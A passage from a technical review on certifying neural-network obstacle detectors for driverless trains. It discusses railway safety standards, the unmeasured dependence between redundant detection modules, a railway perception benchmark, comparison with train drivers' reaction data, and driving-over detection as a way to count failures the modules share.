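The paper calls the detector "already certifiable today" for slow freight trains, but its conclusion notes that the railway standard EN 50129 lets designers use redundancy to make a system fail-safe only against random hardware faults. The standard gives no credit for redundancy against design mistakes or imperfect training, which are the failures the three modules are supposed to catch. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore rely on ANSI/UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, which lets an applicant take such failures into account. Peleska and colleagues add ISO 21448. ANSI/UL 4600 contains no numerical targets linked to safety integrity levels, so the 10⁻⁷ figure has to come from elsewhere. Calling the detector certifiable was premature because its error rates came from other systems and nobody had measured the dependence between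 the modules.

The researchers also admit that their tests take considerable effort because engineers must repeat them after every retraining. They recommend first checking whether the network gives different answers to nearly identical images, so that fewer networks fail the long tests.

Since then, other researchers have begun to supply some of the missing data. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) presents what it calls the first benchmark suite for perception on railways. The suite includes object detection, with images of stations, cities, countryside and staged scenes. Engineers could run several detectors on such images and count how often they miss the same object. The benchmark would not show how often obstacles occur on a particular route, and its mix of scenes may not match real operation. On the operating conditions, *Milestone Determination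 for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) cites DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a German specification from May 2025 for describing operating domains in rail transport.

European law may also allow approval without a target such as 10⁻⁷. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) says that Implementing Regulation 402/2013 permits a simplified approach if a computer vision system has functions and interfaces similar to those of the driver it replaces. Tagiew and Balaji say that obstacle detection is the hardest of these functions to compare, because few measurements of drivers exist. They present data on drivers' reaction times and distances from the obstacle at different speeds, with obstacles of different sizes and colour contrasts.

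Such a comparison would avoid multiplying small probabilities that nobody can check. It would still have to cover rare and difficult obstacles, because a detector that reacts faster than a driver on average could miss people a driver would see.

Operators of driverless trains will also need a way to learn about missed obstacles, because nobody on board will notice a collision. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) investigates how a train can sense that it has driven over something, with tests on a track provided by the German railway company Havelländische Eisenbahn. An operator could compare the driving-over signals with the obstacle detector's log. A collision without a preceding warning would mean that all the modules had missed the same object, and counting such cases would give a direct estimate of how often they fail together.
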